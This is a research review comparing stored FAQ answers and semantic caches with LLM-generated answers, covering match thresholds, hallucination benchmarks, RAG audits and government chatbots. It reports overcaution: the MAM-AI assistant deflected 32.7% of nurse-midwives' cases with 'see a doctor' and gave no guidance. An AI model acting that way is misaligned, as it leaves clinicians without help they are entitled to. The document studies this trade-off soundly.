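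Seven years later, Rodrigues and Vas fine-tuned a RoBERTa classifier that recognised 58.1% of the out-of-scope queries, almost the same as the 59.2% BERT had recognised with the same number of examples. Claude Haiku recognised 85.6% with no training on the task.

That is a large gain, but Claude did worse on questions that had a matching intent. The published scores imply that it declined about 158 of the 4,500 questions it should have answered, against about 11 for RoBERTa, and it also chose the wrong intent more often. Counting both kinds of mismatch over all 5,500 test questions, RoBERTa made about 590 and Claude about 470. On these figures, Claude makes fewer mismatches if more than roughly 11% of questions ask for something that isn't on the list. That share was 18% in the test, and it may well be higher for a list of only 41 answers.

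### What a higher threshold costs

Much of the recent evidence on match thresholds comes from *semantic caches*, which store a language model's earlier answers and return one when a new prompt is similar enough to an old one. This saves the cost of asking the model again. The matching decision is the same as for an FAQ, but no person has approved the stored answers, and a prompt without a match goes to the model, so the user still gets an answer.

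Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, replayed 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 web searches through a cache at different thresholds. Both columns for each dataset are shares of all requests.

| Match threshold | Chat: answered from store | Chat: mismatches | Search: answered from store | Search: mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
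| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

A service with only stored answers would leave every request below the threshold unanswered, which would be nearly nine in ten searches at a threshold of 0.99.

The extra answers gained by lowering the threshold are much less accurate than the average answer. On the search data, lowering it from 0.97 to 0.80 lets the software answer another 57.5% of requests, but more than half of those extra answers are wrong. Under Chow's rule, they are worth giving only if a wrong answer is less than about twice as bad as no answer.

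The true error rates are lower than the table's. In a blinded check, people found that the datasets often labelled acceptable answers as wrong, including about 80% of the supposed mismatches between 0.97 and 0.99. The trade-off remains, but 34.3% is not a reliable forecast for a real service.

In a test closer to an ordinary FAQ, developers of a financial-services FAQ system took 100 questions from banks' websites and wrote ten variations of each, according to their account on the trade site InfoQ. They tried seven embedding models, starting with an empty cache and a threshold of 0.7. Depending on the model, between 19% and 99% of queries received a wrong answer.

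Two models gave nearly every pair of questions a similarity score above 0.7. Only one query in 1,000 went to the language model, so the cache apparently held a single answer and returned it for all the others. That answer was right only for the nine other variations of the same question, which would explain the 99% error rate.

Tuning the threshold for each model reduced wrong answers to between 13% and 27% of queries. Loading the cache in advance with all 100 correct entries, plus 300 similar but different questions, reduced them to between 6% and 18% at the same thresholds and increased coverage. Many of the mismatches had occurred because the right entry was missing and the system returned a similar one instead. After the developers also kept typing errors and vague or very short questions out of the stored entries, the best model answered 77.6% of queries and got 3.8% of all queries wrong,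 so about one in twenty of its answers was a mismatch.

Some of the variations had no good match. One of the ten ways of asking how to cancel a payment was "I need to stop something I did". The right reply is a follow-up question, so a system that can only match or decline will look worse on such a test than it would if it could ask one.

### Why similar wording misleads

The banking developers' system returned instructions for closing an investment account when a customer wrote "I don't want this card anymore", with a similarity score of 88.7%. It answered a request for ATM locations with instructions for checking a loan balance, with a score of 80.9%. Embedding size is not a limit on a list this short, so the problem is which differences between questions the models give the most weight.

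Retrieval models tend to miss negation. A benchmark called NevIR pairs two questions that differ in a negation with two documents, each of which answers one of the questions. A model passes only if it ranks the right document first both times, so guessing scores 25%. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) confirms that most retrieval models do no better than random ranking, and some do worse. Language models used as rerankers did best, but not as well as people. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports scores from 8.1 to 40.6 on the same benchmark. A library user who asks which items cannot be renewed may therefore get the answer about items that can.

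Names and dates cause trouble for a similar reason. They take up little of the sentence but change the whole answer. One dataset that Xin and Abouelseoud used contains questions about George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush, whose names differ by one initial. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) tested business questions, where a query might name a different region or period from the stored one. Of the 200 test queries, 146 resembled a stored query but needed a different answer, and all 146 passed the similarity filter. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, on 10,000 synthetic prompts with similar wording but different items. Every answer GPTCache reused was wrong.

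A wrong match is harder for the user to spot when the stored question leaves out a condition that the user included. The banking system matched "How do I buy stocks after hours?" to the general entry on buying stocks. That answer is correct and on the right subject, but trading after hours has its own rules. The system also matched "Can I skip my loan payment this month" to "What happens if I miss a loan payment", so a customer who asked whether they could skip a payment read about the consequences of missing one.

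One remedy is to compare the details separately. The business-data system also checked whether the two queries named the same things and asked for the same kind of result. These checks blocked all 146 false matches, and the system still found 47 of the 54 true ones. The result is impressive, but the test was small, and the checks probably work best on business queries because these have a regular form, with a measure, a place and a period. Questions from the public are messier. Xin and Abouelseoud tried a simpler check, requiring the two questions' main verbs to agree. It separates "cancel my subscription" from "pause my subscription", but not "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio". Most of the remaining false matches were of this second, harder kind, and the check did not help their reranker on any of three datasets.

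They also measured how much a second check on near matches, those scoring between 0.80 and 0.97, could achieve in principle. A perfect check would let the cache answer up to 20.6% more of the chat prompts and 27.9% more of the searches with no increase in errors. An off-the-shelf reranker, with its cut-off calibrated on earlier requests, gained only about 1 to 3 percentage points on chat. On the searches, 23 of the 36 settings they tried did worse than moving the threshold. After fine-tuning on labelled near matches from the same dataset, the reranker beat the plain threshold at all 18 points tested, across three datasets.

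Fine-tuning did not always work on real customer-service messages. It helped slightly on Amazon's support traffic from Twitter, but on Comcast's it lowered the probability that the reranker scored a right match above a wrong one from 0.86 to 0.68. The model had learned from outdated conditions, since only 1.0% of near matches were usable in the training period, compared with 5.2% in the later test period. Xin has a commercial product of this type, but the paper reports so many failures of its own method that it does not read as promotion.

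### The error guarantee in vCache

Using a single threshold for every entry is crude, because some questions have close neighbours and others have none. In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) let a semantic cache learn a separate threshold for each entry and proved a limit on its errors.

The operator first chooses the highest acceptable error rate, δ. When a prompt arrives, the cache finds the nearest entry and either reuses its answer or asks the language model. Each time it asks the model, it also records the similarity score and whether the new answer agrees with the stored one. From these records it estimates the probability p that the stored answer is correct at a given similarity s, using an S-shaped curve:

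p(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(s − t))).

Here t is the entry's own threshold and γ sets how steeply the curve rises. If the cache asks the model with probability q, it makes an error only when it reuses an answer and that answer is wrong. It therefore needs

(1 − q)(1 − p) ≤ δ, which is the same as q ≥ (1 − δ − p) ÷ (1 − p).

Suppose the maximum error rate, δ, is 2% and the probability that the stored answer is right, p, is 90%. Then the probability of generating a new answer, q, must be at least 0.8, so the cache may reuse the stored answer at most one time in five. Once p reaches 98%, the cache may reuse it every time. Because p is estimated from only a few observations, vCache uses a deliberately low value for p.

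Schroeder and colleagues tested vCache with three embedding models and up to 150,000 queries, and found that its error rate stayed below δ. It made up to 26 times fewer errors than fixed thresholds, or reused up to 12.5 times as many answers.

The proof holds only if the prompts are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change and the S-shaped curve describes each entry correctly. The first condition is doubtful for any service whose users all start asking about the same deadline in the same week. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested vCache in 15 combinations of dataset and error limit, some with topics that shifted over time. It kept to the limit in 14 and exceeded it by 43% at worst. A fixed threshold of 0.97 led to error rates as high as ten times the limit. When topics arrived in sequence, a threshold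 calibrated on the first tenth of the data and then frozen ended at 11 to 13 times the limit. An election office that sets its threshold in a quiet month and doesn't update it takes much the same risk.

The guarantee is also limited because it counts a stored answer as correct if it agrees with what the language model would have said, even if the model is wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a reimplementation on tasks where the model was right only 8% to 38% of the time. Measured against reference answers, between 62% and 92% of the reused answers were wrong. An FAQ service could avoid this problem, but it would need people to judge whether the approved answer fits the question.

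δ limits errors as a share of all requests, not as a share of reused answers. When Xin and Abouelseoud ran their version of vCache on questions from Quora with δ at 1%, it reused answers for 0.12% of requests and was wrong on 0.09%. That is well within the limit, yet about three quarters of the reused answers were labelled wrong. A limit on errors across all requests is too easy to meet for a service that declines when it has no match, because every refusal counts as a success.

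vCache's caution has a price too. Cui and colleagues found that it used only 12% to 55% of the errors it was allowed on three datasets, and so sent many prompts to the model unnecessarily. An entry needs at least four observations of its own before vCache will reuse it. With an ever-growing cache, many entries never get that far. A fixed list of a few dozen FAQ entries should collect observations much faster, so the method may suit an FAQ better than it suits the caches it was designed for.

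### The HIV questions in Nigeria

Martin, Pande and colleagues, in *Domain-specific Embeddings for Question-Answering Systems* (2024), tested matching with its intended users. They were building a health-coaching chatbot for young Nigerians living with HIV, and decided against generated answers for four reasons. Language models produce false statements, which is dangerous in health coaching. The questions are intimate, and sending them to an outside company's model would risk exposing them. The models of the time handled Nigerian Pidgin poorly. The answers also had to suit the users' social and economic situation.

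The team assembled more than 400 questions with answers, in English and Pidgin. The questions came from users, HIV counsellors and ChatGPT. Some of the stored answers began as ChatGPT drafts, which Nigerian health experts then revised.

The researchers compared three embedding models on held-out questions from a set of 1,552 question-answer pairs, on 50 new questions that GPT-3.5 wrote in English, and on Pidgin translations of those 50. The model they chose put the right answer first for 91.0% of the held-out questions, 85.7% of the new English questions and 91.8% of the Pidgin translations. Another model averaged slightly higher, 90.2% against 89.5%, but its results varied more.

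The chatbot retrieves up to ten candidates and asks the user to confirm, with questions such as "Did I understand that correctly, that you wanted to know…". It rejects anything scoring below 0.2 and asks the user to rephrase. Confirmation makes this low threshold less risky, because the user can reject a wrong question before reading its answer.

Representatives of the user group then asked the chatbot 126 questions of their own. They said it understood 95 (75%), and they were fully satisfied with 86 of the answers. The 75% is lower than the figure of about 90% for questions written by GPT-3.5, as one would expect when real people write the questions. Nearly half of the failures came from five users, whose questions may have been ambiguous or outside the list.

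Martin and colleagues had hoped similarity matching would reduce the number of questions the chatbot couldn't answer. They don't report how many questions went unanswered with and without it, so the study cannot show whether it did. They also don't say how many of the 31 questions the chatbot failed to understand were mismatches and how many were refusals, although these are very different failures for a patient asking about medication.

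## Tests and audits of generated answers

A test of generated answers should count refusals as well as errors, because users are also worse off when they get no answer. Some published tests include both numbers, but for others the reader has to work out the missing one.

### Answers from training alone

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the company Artificial Analysis, tests how well language models recall difficult facts in fields such as business, health, law and software. It ranks models by a net score, which is the percentage of questions they answer correctly minus the percentage they answer wrongly, so declining to answer neither adds nor subtracts points. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%.

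The ranking also includes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. It divides a model's wrong answers by all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that got 95 questions out of 100 right and the other five wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, but it gets only about 5% of all questions wrong. The published scores are enough to work out a fuller breakdown (approximate, and with partial answers counted as unanswered):

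| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on an earlier version of the test | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The scores behind the first row come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the leading models were right only slightly more often than wrong. Gemini's share of right answers has since risen by about five percentage points, while its share of wrong answers has fallen from 41% to about 5%. Most of the improvement came from declining to answer, although the gain in knowledge is probably larger than five points because the newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy.

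Under the rule described earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon is a better choice than Claude Fable 5.1 when a wrong answer is more than about one and a half times as bad as no answer. I expect wrong answers to be well above that threshold for most questions about voting or medicine.

### Answers written with web search

Search helps a great deal with short factual questions. GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA correctly in the February 2026 experiment described earlier. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. About 3% of the test's questions are thought to be faulty, so that score is close to the highest the test can measure.

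Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, do a little worse on the same questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of 4,326 searches that the AI company Oumi ran for the *New York Times*. The summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% by February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Google says the study has "serious holes".

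Few people ask a chatbot questions like those in SimpleQA. OpenAI's figures for its 2025 models come from ordinary ChatGPT traffic with browsing switched on. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 4.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Both models are now old, but the gap between them shows how quickly an error rate can go out of date.

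Long answers on specialist subjects are much harder. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had a second language model ask two follow-up questions per conversation. They told the tested models to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge opened the sources and checked up to five claims from each answer. A claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it, so a true claim with the wrong source counted too. For programming, the judge scored each answer as a whole, looking for invented software packages and functions instead.

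| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

These models are about a year old, and newer ones would presumably do better. The questions are also far harder than those in a typical FAQ. The findings about search still apply. It cut the average rate considerably but left it far above zero, and it did not help GPT-5.2 with law or Claude with programming.

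The rate usually rose as a conversation went on, except in programming. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own earlier mistakes, since 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer turned up again later. A stored answer doesn't have this problem, because the system returns the same text whatever came before.

The main test scores only the claims a model makes, so declining earns no credit. In a separate test of short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but little-known ones. The models were more likely to decline the questions about invented items. A few traces of a real item in the training data may make a guess worthwhile, for the reasons Kalai and colleagues give. Models may therefore also guess at the opening hours and fees of local services, which are real but little known.

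### Whether cited pages support the claims

A link under an answer is only useful if the linked page supports the answer. On the questions about research papers, search reduced bad references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But even with search, the cited source didn't support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

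Part of this problem is that many research papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they often cited papers they had not read in full. An election office that publishes its rules as PDFs may have the same problem.

In the latest test of an everyday product, Oumi found that Google's summaries became more accurate while their links became less useful for checking them. The Decoder reports that the linked sources failed to verify 37% of the correct summaries in October 2025 and 56% in February 2026. The newer model may have drawn more of its answers from training and attached links that only roughly fitted, although the test can't confirm this.

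Oumi also broke the newer summaries into 4,876 claims and found that the cited sources supported 67% of them. Based on the published breakdown, about 12% of the unsupported claims were in summaries that gave a wrong answer, compared with about 6% of the supported claims. Lack of support is therefore a weak sign of a wrong answer, and summaries containing supported claims can still be wrong.

The percentages depend on the method. According to Oumi, GPT-5 judged whether each summary was correct, while Oumi's own tool judged whether the sources supported it. The software extracted only the passage the summary cited, so it may have missed support elsewhere on the page.

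A page's support for an answer is worth little if the page is wrong. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published articles about them. Publishing a correction evidently doesn't ensure that a chatbot will use it, which matters to any office that changes a deadline and updates only its website.

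### Where retrieval-augmented generation goes wrong

An organisation can avoid unreliable web pages by limiting a RAG system to trusted documents. The system can still fail to find the right passage, misread a passage it has found, or add something that the passage doesn't contain. These failures need different fixes, because improving the search won't help if the model's answers don't follow the passages it retrieves.

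Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, tested the steps separately. MAM-AI is a prototype assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. It searches 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents and gives the best three to a small language model, Gemma 4 E4B. For about 70% of 3,185 test queries, at least one of the three passages was complete and specific. For the rest, the model had at best a partial answer to work from. The best of the seven retrievers compared, a cloud service, found a complete and specific passage for only 75% of queries.

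In a test on 312 clinical cases written by Kenyan nurses, a better embedding model raised the share of retrieved passages that were relevant from 27% to 40% but barely improved the answers. They contained 12.5% of the key facts from an expert's reference answer before the change and 12.6% after it, compared with 17.8% when the model received no passages. A pooled search by all seven retrievers found relevant material in the guidelines for 96.5% of the cases. Ren concludes that the weak point was how the small model used the passages it received.

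The cases called for broad clinical advice, much of which the model may already have known, so this doesn't show that retrieval is useless in general. But without the right page, a model can only guess a county's drop-off hours.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of retrieved passages as *sufficient* if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. This can be judged without knowing the true answer, so it distinguishes cases where the model wasn't given the information from cases where it failed to use it. For the voter who moved, a paragraph giving the 30-day deadline for new addresses would be sufficient, but one on registering at 18 would not.

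Large models of the time, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, usually answered well when the retrieved passages contained enough information, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when they didn't. Smaller models often made mistakes or declined even with sufficient passages. Gemma, a small model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Passages on roughly the right subject seem to have made it more likely to answer, even though they lacked the information needed to answer correctly.

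Insufficient passages can still help a model answer correctly. They can supply a missing link in a chain of facts or clarify an ambiguous question, and the model can fill in the rest from training. A system that declined whenever the passages were insufficient would therefore lose some good answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined a judgment of sufficiency with the model's own confidence, and had the system decline when the two together predicted an error. This raised the share of correct answers among those the system still gave by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. In a RAG system, the combined score works roughly like a match threshold for stored answers, and a developer has to tune it in much the same way.

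### The audit of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues tested commercial RAG systems whose vendors had claimed that retrieval avoids or eliminates hallucinations. In 2024 they put just over 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools, and GPT-4 without retrieval. Their definition of hallucination, given earlier, covers false citations as well as false statements. They counted refusals and answers without supporting sources as incomplete.

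Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval seems to have helped, but far less than the advertising suggested.

Ask Practical Law AI, the other Thomson Reuters tool, hallucinated on 17% of the questions, the same rate as Lexis+ AI. That rate understates the risk of relying on a full answer from Ask Practical Law AI, because more than 60% of its responses were incomplete. Among the rest, over four in ten were hallucinations, compared with about two in ten for Lexis+ AI.

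The legal research tools made several kinds of error. Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that doesn't exist. Lexis+ AI relied on a real but outdated case when it applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Justice Ginsburg joined the majority in the case that legalised same-sex marriage, but when Ask Practical Law AI was asked why she dissented, it failed to correct the premise and added more false details.

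The test included questions with false premises and questions about recently changed law, which are more likely to cause errors than a lawyer's everyday searches. The tools have also changed since 2024, so the rates are best treated as historical. The problem with overruled law, however, could affect any collection of documents that keeps old pages alongside new ones.

### Medical answers and the price of declining

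Tests of general chatbots in late 2024 give some idea of what medical RAG systems were meant to improve on. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, put 222 patients' questions to four chatbots and had physicians grade the replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them. The physicians judged between 21.6% and 43.2% of the replies problematic, depending on the chatbot, and between 5% and 13% unsafe. A reply was "problematic" if it was worse than a specialist's written reply, which included leaving out something important. The grading instructions give the example of advice on a child's fever that fails to mention that a baby under three months with a high temperature needs emergency care. A doctor who writes a stored answer can include that warning once, and it will appear every time the answer is returned.

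A Japanese study by Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao, *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, shows how much the choice of documents can affect a chatbot's answers. They wrote 62 questions about cancer. The National Cancer Center's information website covered 31 of them but not the other 31, which were based on posts to Yahoo!'s question-and-answer site. Chatbots built on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 answered every question in three ways: from the Center's website, from the top ten Google results, and with no documents. Their instructions were to say so if they didn't know the answer.

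| Chatbot | Answered | Declined | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved website, GPT-4 | 22 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| Approved website, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 32 | 2 | 7% |
| Google results, GPT-4 | 30 | 32 | 8 | 27% |
| Google results, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 12 | 14 | 28% |
| No documents, GPT-4 | 62 | 0 | 23 | 37% |
| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 0 | 25 | 40% |

Nishisako and colleagues defined a hallucination as a false or unsubstantiated statement that could cause medical harm. One chatbot with no documents to draw on named a hospital that doesn't exist. GPT-4 with Google results recommended turkey tail when asked which mushroom works best against cancer. The researchers did not check the web pages behind such answers, so the model may just have repeated what was on them.

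With the approved website, both models declined all 31 questions that the site did not cover, as a good stored-answer system would have done. But GPT-4 also declined nine of the 31 questions that the site covered, possibly because the search missed the right page. Compared with GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with the website avoided 23 hallucinations but declined 40 questions. That is the better result if a harmful answer is more than about 1.7 times as bad as no answer.

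Zero errors in 22 answers is encouraging but weak evidence, since a true error rate of 10% would produce that result about one time in ten. According to the paper's abstract, two independent reviewers graded the answers, but its list of limitations mentions a single reviewer. Uncertainty about the grading can't explain a difference as large as that between 0 and 23, but the smaller differences may not be reliable.

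For MAM-AI in Zanzibar, refusals were the main problem at first. Its model *deflected* 32.7% of the Kenyan cases, meaning it told the user to see a doctor instead of giving initial guidance. The user is a nurse-midwife, who may have no doctor to ask, so this advice may be less sensible than it would be for a patient. Ren rewrote the instructions to state that the user was a clinician and to require concrete first steps before any referral. Deflections fell to 3.2%, and the share of the expert's key facts included in the answers rose from 13.9% to 27.9%.

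Potentially harmful answers rose from 12.8% to 15.7%. The number of answers graded as dangerous, the most serious category, rose from zero to one. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed that answer and judged it to be standard first aid for a choking child, so the grade was probably a false alarm. Ren's change removed about 92 deflections and added about nine potentially harmful answers, which is worthwhile only if a potentially harmful answer is less than about ten times as bad as a deflection. This ratio is rough because the new instructions also changed answers that had not been deflections.

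The same instructions had a worse effect on another small model, Gemma 3n, which had hardly deflected any questions before. Its dangerous answers rose from four to eleven. One answer recommended ceftriaxone for a jaundiced two-week-old, although this antibiotic can cause brain damage in jaundiced newborns. A far larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, did better with a longer version of the instructions. Its potentially harmful answers fell from 8.3% to 4.2%, while the share of key facts rose from 29.5% to 55.3%. A capable enough model can therefore give more helpful answers without giving more harmful ones.

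A language model graded all these answers. In a check against physicians, it agreed with 84% of their judgments that an answer met a requirement, but with only 68% of their judgments that it didn't. Ren has no clinical training and says clinicians still need to review the assessments. No midwife has yet used the system in a field trial.

### Official information

Questions about public services suit an audit because they often have a definite answer on a government page. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, used more than 22,000 prompts, such as "How do I apply for universal credit?", to compare chatbots' answers with official sources. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes the findings, published in early 2026. Many answers were correct, but quality varied widely, especially on less common questions. The models attempted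 every question, even when their answers were incomplete or wrong, and rarely produced a response such as "I don't know".

Two of the errors would have mattered to the people asking. An answer from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, wrongly stated that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. A small OpenAI model gave the wrong conditions for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. The answers also tended to be long, which buried the important facts and left more room for mistakes. Computer Weekly gives no overall error rate, and the models it names are mostly small or old, so the audit is better evidence about the kinds of error than about how often the best current systems make them.

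Results on common voting questions are much better. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries by checking their factual claims against official state websites. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of 281 ChatGPT responses and 6.9% of 216 Google responses contained an error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 responses.

That is a striking improvement, but the second figure has limits. At least 79 of the 402 responses were lists of links with no text, so they couldn't misstate a deadline. The second round also covered three states instead of six and repeated a small set of questions, such as "How do I get registered to vote in Michigan?". It included no questions like "Can I register to vote if I moved last month?", where the answer depends on the voter's circumstances. Still, given these results, stored answers could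 be only slightly more accurate than generated ones on the ordinary questions that make up much of an election FAQ.

Answers without errors could still be incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its responses, and Google's summaries did so in 44.4%. Most of the omissions involved Arizona, where at least nine candidates had declared and others were still filing. A stored list of candidates could also become outdated, but the office that receives the filings knows when its list has changed, and a safer FAQ entry would link to that official list.

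Generated answers often lacked such a link. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 39.4% of its responses. The rate was 88.2% for questions about the nearest polling place, where it had no access to the user's address, but only 33.6% for the other questions. States United treats these referrals as the most important measure of usefulness. That may be too strict for someone who only wants the date of the primary and receives the correct one, but it is reasonable for a voter who has to complete a registration form. A developer can use ordinary software to attach the link to every answer instead of relying on the model to include it.

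On or around 2 February 2026, Google began responding to election questions with lists of links instead of written summaries, in effect abstaining from answering, though the summaries reappeared on some days. Before the change, 55.6% of the summaries mentioned an official state election website. The lists contained more links than the summaries, an average of 9.6 compared with 3.7, but no text to tell voters which link came from the election office.

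## Direct comparisons on the same questions

The tests described so far measured stored and generated answers on different questions, so comparing their error rates doesn't show which kind is safer. A few studies put the same questions to both, or come close. Generated answers did better in one and stored answers in another, but the way each study was set up may explain much of its result.

### Charlie and the public AI tools

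The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) announced a chatbot called Charlie in 2020. By late 2025, people had asked it more than 18 million questions, according to *CRA billed taxpayers over $18 million for AI chatbot* (2025), a Juno News story copied in the AI Incident Database. The reporter, Justin Escoto, describes Charlie as rule-based rather than generative.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) is mainly an audit of the agency's telephone service, but the auditors also asked Charlie and some public AI tools six tax questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two of the six accurately, and the public tools answered five.

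Six questions are too few to establish much. Suppose the AI tools were right on three questions that Charlie got wrong, and the two sides did equally well on the rest. If neither side were really better, each of those three questions would be equally likely to favour either side, and all three would favour the same side one time in four.

The auditors also don't name the AI tools, list the questions or explain how they combined several tools' results into a single score. If they gave credit whenever any of the tools was right, five out of six overstates how often a person using one tool would get a correct answer. Their description of the audit's samples covers the test calls, the recorded calls and the quality evaluations but omits the chatbot test, which suggests the test was a side check.

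At a parliamentary committee hearing, an MP asked how Charlie, the agency's specialised tool, could do worse than tools that anyone can use. Auditor General Karen Hogan replied that Charlie had only general information about personal income tax, so it did poorly on business questions (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). Missing content would fit Charlie's score of two out of six, since only two of the questions were about individual taxes, but Hogan did not say which two it got right.

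When an entry is missing, a good stored-answer system declines to answer. The auditors don't report whether Charlie declined the four questions it failed or returned entries about something else, and this could reverse the ranking. If Charlie declined all four and the AI tools' one failure was a wrong answer, Charlie was safer as long as a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as no answer. If Charlie instead gave four wrong answers, the AI tools were safer however bad a wrong answer is.

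Another possible cause is brevity, since the auditors found that Charlie's replies tended to be short and gave little context. A short answer can still be accurate, and the auditors graded accuracy and completeness separately when they tested the agency's telephone staff, but they published only accuracy for the chatbots. If they marked a reply wrong because it left out a condition, the agency would need to rewrite the stored text, and better matching would not help.

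A chatbot that declines a question usually sends the person to the phone, so the results for telephone staff matter too. The auditors made 167 test calls between February and May 2025. Staff accurately answered only 17% of general questions about individual taxes, compared with 56% for benefits and 54% for business taxes. Callers who reached someone in 2024–25 had waited 31 minutes on average. Being sent to the phone was therefore far worse for a Canadian taxpayer than the brief call imagined earlier, which strengthens the case for a system that attempts an answer.

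Charlie scored 33% across all three subjects, while the staff averaged about 42%. The staff's 17% is not comparable with Charlie's score because it does not cover all three subjects.

### The generative chatbot that followed

The Canada Revenue Agency was already using a test version of a generative chatbot before the audit period ended. Its briefing for the hearings on the audit, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), reports that this version answered over 1.5 million questions from April to August 2025. The auditors don't say when they tested the chatbot, but they call it Charlie and describe it as a tool for frequently asked questions, so they presumably tested the older system.

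In October 2025 the new chatbot drew on about 6,000 of the agency's web pages. The agency planned to extend it to more than 18,000 by early November, partly to give businesses better answers. Generation has a practical advantage here because the chatbot could use the existing business pages, whereas Charlie's developers would have had to write a new entry for each question.

There is little published evidence of the new chatbot's accuracy. According to the AI Incident Database, documents tabled in Parliament in December 2025 listed a 70% "accuracy threshold" for the chatbot and about 90% for a new, unreleased version. The database entry doesn't specify which questions the agency used or who marked the answers, and the 70% threshold may be a pass mark rather than a measured result.

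The agency added that it could not determine the exact number of correct answers without reviewing every transcript. An exact count does require that, but a random sample of 400 transcripts would have estimated a 90% accuracy rate to within about three percentage points. The agency also reported that 70% of users reached their "goal" in November, but that figure may include users who were given a wrong answer, such as an incorrect filing deadline, and believed it.

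The agency's own marking may be unreliable. Its evaluators rated every business-tax call in one sample accurate and complete, but when the Auditor General of Canada reviewed the same evaluations, it found that only 90% of the calls were accurate and 50% were complete. In another case, an evaluator marked a call as accurate after checking only one of the answers, and the others were wrong.

In February 2026, the Canada Revenue Agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) put staff accuracy at 92% but gave no figure for the chatbot, which it still called a beta. The agency's page for users, *CRA's online chat services*, warns that the chatbot's information may not be fully accurate and that people use it at their own risk. It also advises them to ask "When are individual taxes due?" instead of "When are taxes due?". Vague questions apparently cause trouble for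 this generator as well as for systems that match stored answers.

Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, reports a similar gap at the US tax agency, where a government inspector found the data on chatbot performance too unreliable to show whether the chatbots work well. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, notes that incorrect answers could lead people to file incorrect tax returns.

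The nearest later measurement in Canada comes from a separate service called AI Answers, which covers the whole federal government. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with special instructions for ten institutions, including the tax agency. Canada.ca (2025) gives the results of three trials:

| Trial | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
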